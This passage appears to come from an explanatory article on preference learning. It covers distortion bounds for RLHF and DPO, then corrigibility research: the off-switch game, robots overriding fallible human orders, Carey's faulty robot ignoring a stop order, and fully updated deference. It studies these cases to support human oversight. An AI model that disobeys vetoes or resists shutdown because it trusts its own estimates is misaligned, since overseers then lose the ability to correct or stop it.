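If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below c(β) when there are many possible answers. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. On average, people value the special answer about five times as much as any other, and c(10) is 5. But every pair of answers splits 50–50 in the pooled choices, so no method can identify the special answer from the data.

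The shape of the softmax curve causes this. A tiny preference of size d shifts a person's choice probability by about βd/4, while a preference of size 1 shifts it by σ(β) − ½, which is never more than a half. Small preferences therefore count for more per unit of utility, and c(β) is the ratio of the two rates. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight, so the pooled choices average people's utilities almost correctly and c(β) is close to 1. But a small β also makes choices noisier, so each one carries less information and developers need many more of them.

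When each person makes two or more comparisons, the same lower limit holds for any method that gives little weight to an answer that loses to every other, as reward models and DPO both do. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of both is at most c(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible.

| β | c(β) | c(β)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
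| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 |

To compare the earlier example of A and B with these limits, we divide its utilities by 5 and multiply β by 5, so β = 10 becomes β = 50. If we count each person's less preferred answer as worth 0, the model that gives everyone A achieves an average utility of 0.06 instead of 0.4. This loss, a factor of 6.7, is well within the limits.

Keeping the model close to its starting point can greatly increase the worst-case distortion. Gölz and colleagues construct problems in which the distortion of reward models and DPO grows exponentially with β. Nearly all comparisons in these problems involve a third answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the trained model can realistically give only those two. If developers also choose the pairs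 in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit for a given β. But in the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the compared answers come from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can grow exponentially in that case, and have only a lower bound of about β.

An alternative called Nash learning reaches c(β) exactly for any population, set of compared pairs and starting model. It finds the maximal lottery described earlier, with a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, and it does not have to fit conflicting choices with a single set of scores.

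These limits assume that everyone gets the same model. If a chatbot's input included the user's group, it could give A to those who prefer A and B to the rest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per person and guarantees a distortion of c(β) within each group on a list, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test that simulated choices from people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

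Asking each person for more than a single comparison could also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. All of these results also assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. The choices of B's supporters would look exactly the same whether they cared more than A's supporters or just had a higher β.

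### Where developers still use it

The Bradley–Terry loss was still the standard way to train a reward model in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, calls it the most common objective, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard recipe. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that standard training procedures fit a random utility model, usually the Gumbel one. These sources describe common practice and don't show how much of any particular company's training relies on choices modeled this way.

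When a program can check an answer, developers increasingly train models without using anyone's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an answer earns 1 if it passes an automatic check, such as running the code or comparing a mathematical result with the correct one, and 0 if it doesn't (*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and has fewer errors for the model to exploit than a learned reward. It reserves learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

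Checking answers removes the annotators' β but not necessarily the softmax. If developers keep the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/τ). A model that was right 10% of the time before training would be right 45% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 99.96% of the time at τ = 0.1. All correct answers become more likely by the same factor, so a clumsy solution that was twice as common as an elegant one stays twice as common.

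For tasks that no program can check, an AI model often replaces the annotator. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, preference labels now usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a judge that gives only a score with one that writes out an assessment. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but still fits it to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, averaging over the different lines of reasoning it might have written.

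An AI judge is cheap enough to run many times on every pair, so its error rates should be easy to measure unless it always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

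## When should a learner follow a fallible choice over its own estimate?

A learner that has studied someone's choices still has to decide when to act on its own estimate and when to let the person choose. Suppose an assistant has drafted an email. It thinks sending the email is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while not sending it is worth 0. Sending it without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The assistant can instead show the email to the person, who knows which value is right but approves or vetoes by the softmax rule.

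The person approves a good email with probability σ(β) = 1/(1 + exp(−β)) and a bad one with probability 1 − σ(β). Asking is therefore worth

0.6σ(β) − 0.4(1 − σ(β)) = σ(β) − 0.4

This is 0.33 at β = 1, so the assistant should ask, but only 0.15 at β = 0.2, so it should send the email. The two options are equally good when σ(β) = 0.6, or β = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

If the assistant's confidence that the email is good is p, and p is at least ½, asking is better when the person's chance of being right, σ(β), exceeds p. This happens when β is greater than ln(p/(1 − p)), a threshold that rises without limit as the assistant becomes more certain.

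| Confidence that the email is good | Value of sending it unasked | β above which asking is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |

Higher stakes lower these thresholds, because a softmax chooser makes fewer mistakes when more depends on the answer. If the email is worth +10 or −10, each threshold is a tenth as large. Lopsided stakes can justify asking someone who is less accurate than the assistant. Suppose the email is worth +1 with probability 99% and −50 otherwise. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 0.49, while asking first has an expected value of 0.72 at β = 1. Asking is better because the person almost never approves the bad email, even though they veto a good one 27% of the time.

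An interruption may also have a cost. If it costs the person 0.1, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.41 to 0.85.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this decision to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. Both want to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what the act is worth.

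If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for their answer than by acting. The person vetoes only harmful acts, and each veto replaces a loss with 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the act's value has nothing to learn from the answer, so any chance of a mistaken answer makes waiting worse than following its own estimate.

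For a softmax chooser, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the act's value follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. They prove that the benefit of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

s² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |m| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The approval curve gives the probability of approval for each value of the act. The first term is the gain from the person's answers depending on the act's value, and the second is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random. If m and β are both 1, waiting gains 0.21 when s is 2 but loses 0.13 when s is 1.

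Their example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. Designers also can't make every robot defer by programming in extra uncertainty, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is of little use. In their simulations, average utility was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

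*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of errors. The decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's accuracy in each case.

The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a robot deciding whether to book a hotel whose value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfect chooser first is worth 40.5. If the person is equally likely to give the wrong answer whatever the stakes, the robot does better by booking without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. A softmax chooser makes most of its mistakes when the hotel is worth close to 0, so they lose little value. Asking such a person is better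 until β falls to about 0.15, when they are wrong about 8% of the time. But Neth's possible causes of error include misheard answers, lies and self-deception, which needn't become rarer as the stakes rise.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening, in which the assistant hears the answer and then decides for itself. In the email example at β = 0.2, a veto lowers the probability that the email is good only from 60% to 55%, so an assistant that listens would still send it. Listening never makes a standard Bayesian learner worse off on average if hearing the answer has no drawbacks of its own, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow a veto.

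Even a perfect chooser may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The robot knows only which system the deletion code was written for. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. Always asking is worth 1 on average, while running old code without asking and asking only about new code is worth 1.75.

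### Following orders or inferring values

A learner that has seen many choices can sometimes do better than by following the latest one. Suppose someone orders one of two reports every day, the same report is always better by 1, β is 1, and errors are independent. They order the better report 73% of the time, so an assistant that always obeys delivers it equally often. Following the majority of the last three orders raises this to 82%, and using the last eleven raises it to 95%.

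*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. A robot that correctly updates its beliefs about the person's values, and then does what looks best, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. The first robot's advantage is eventually larger when the person is less reliable, though noisier orders take longer to learn from. In the long run it obeys only the correct orders, which are 73% of all orders in the example.

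The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. A wrong β can mislead a robot that has a prior, but leaving out something the person values is more dangerous. Suppose a robot's model assumes that utility depends only on length and either rises or falls steadily with the number of words. The person orders a 200-word draft because it is clearer than the 100-word and 300-word ones. No utility in the robot's model makes the middle draft best, so the robot will never follow that order.

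In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models left some out disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but still learned to do better than they would have by following every order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few, and should err on the side of obedience.

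The softmax rule can itself be the wrong model of how people choose. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help simulated people build structures, using eight models of how people behave, and then paired each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with models of people as rational or softmax choosers performed worst.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often its model can explain each order considered alone. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. This test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

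*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this test can't detect. Suppose a programming mistake makes the robot treat two actions as the same one, and it always performs the worse of the two. Its model appears to predict every order perfectly, so the robot passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely, never shutting down if that was the better action.

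### When the learner wrongly distrusts the chooser

A learner can mistake a person's disagreement for carelessness. Suppose the assistant proposed 20 emails, sure that each was worth +1, and the person approved 11 and vetoed nine. If the assistant treats every veto as an error, it estimates β as ln(11/9), or about 0.2. That is below the threshold of 0.41, so it starts sending emails like the one in the first example without asking. But the person may have been right every time, and the assistant wrong about nine emails. Once it stops asking, it stops receiving the vetoes that might have shown this.

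One remedy is to keep the learner uncertain about β. Suppose the assistant thinks β is either 0.2 or 1, which would make the person right 55% or 73% of the time. For a single decision, only the average of these two rates matters, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each β is. If the assistant is 60% sure of its email, it should therefore ask the person when it gives β = 1 a probability of more than about 28%. The answers may also help it revise its estimate of β, which makes asking more valuable. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests going further and considering several models of the person, because no single model will be exactly right.

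The learner must also remain uncertain about the utilities. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated 1,000 robots that each learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while those that kept a probability distribution sometimes did.

These remedies have limits. An assistant that is 90% sure of its email won't ask someone whose β it believes is either 0.2 or 1, however likely it thinks each value is, because even a person with a β of 1 is right only 73% of the time. Uncertainty also shrinks as the learner gathers evidence. A LessWrong article on fully updated deference points out that once a learner had learned all it could from observing people, it would have no further reason to defer to them. This would be harmless only if its conclusions were correct.

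### Deferring for other reasons

Carey argues that whether a learner obeys a stop order shouldn't depend on its own estimates. In one example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so that it estimates the risky action to be worth 2 or 54. If the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey, it takes the risky action even when ordered to stop, because it estimates that stopping would give up something valuable. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the robot can gain in the others.

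If the designers instead build in a stop command that the robot can't overrule, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it does anything else. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The person's judgement still matters, but the designers don't have to trust the robot's assessment of it. Carey proposes a small, simple piece of code for this that programmers could check thoroughly. The code must also give the robot no reason to avoid or disable it, and Carey shows that some simple attempts fail. For example, a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down.

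In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives deference strict priority over the task, so no expected gain from the task can justify ignoring a veto. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar proposal for shutdown commands. A strict rule sometimes means following bad judgement. In the email example, asking someone with a β of 0.2 loses 0.05 on average, while failing to ask someone with a β of 1 loses 0.13. But the examples all treat stopping as harmless, and stopping a car in the middle of a motorway is dangerous. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. Designers would therefore still have to decide what a safe stop is and whose commands count, which would exclude the toddler's.

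People may also want to make some decisions themselves, even if they make them badly. In the first example, if being asked about an email sent in their name is in itself worth 0.1 to the person, asking is better than sending it unasked for any positive β.
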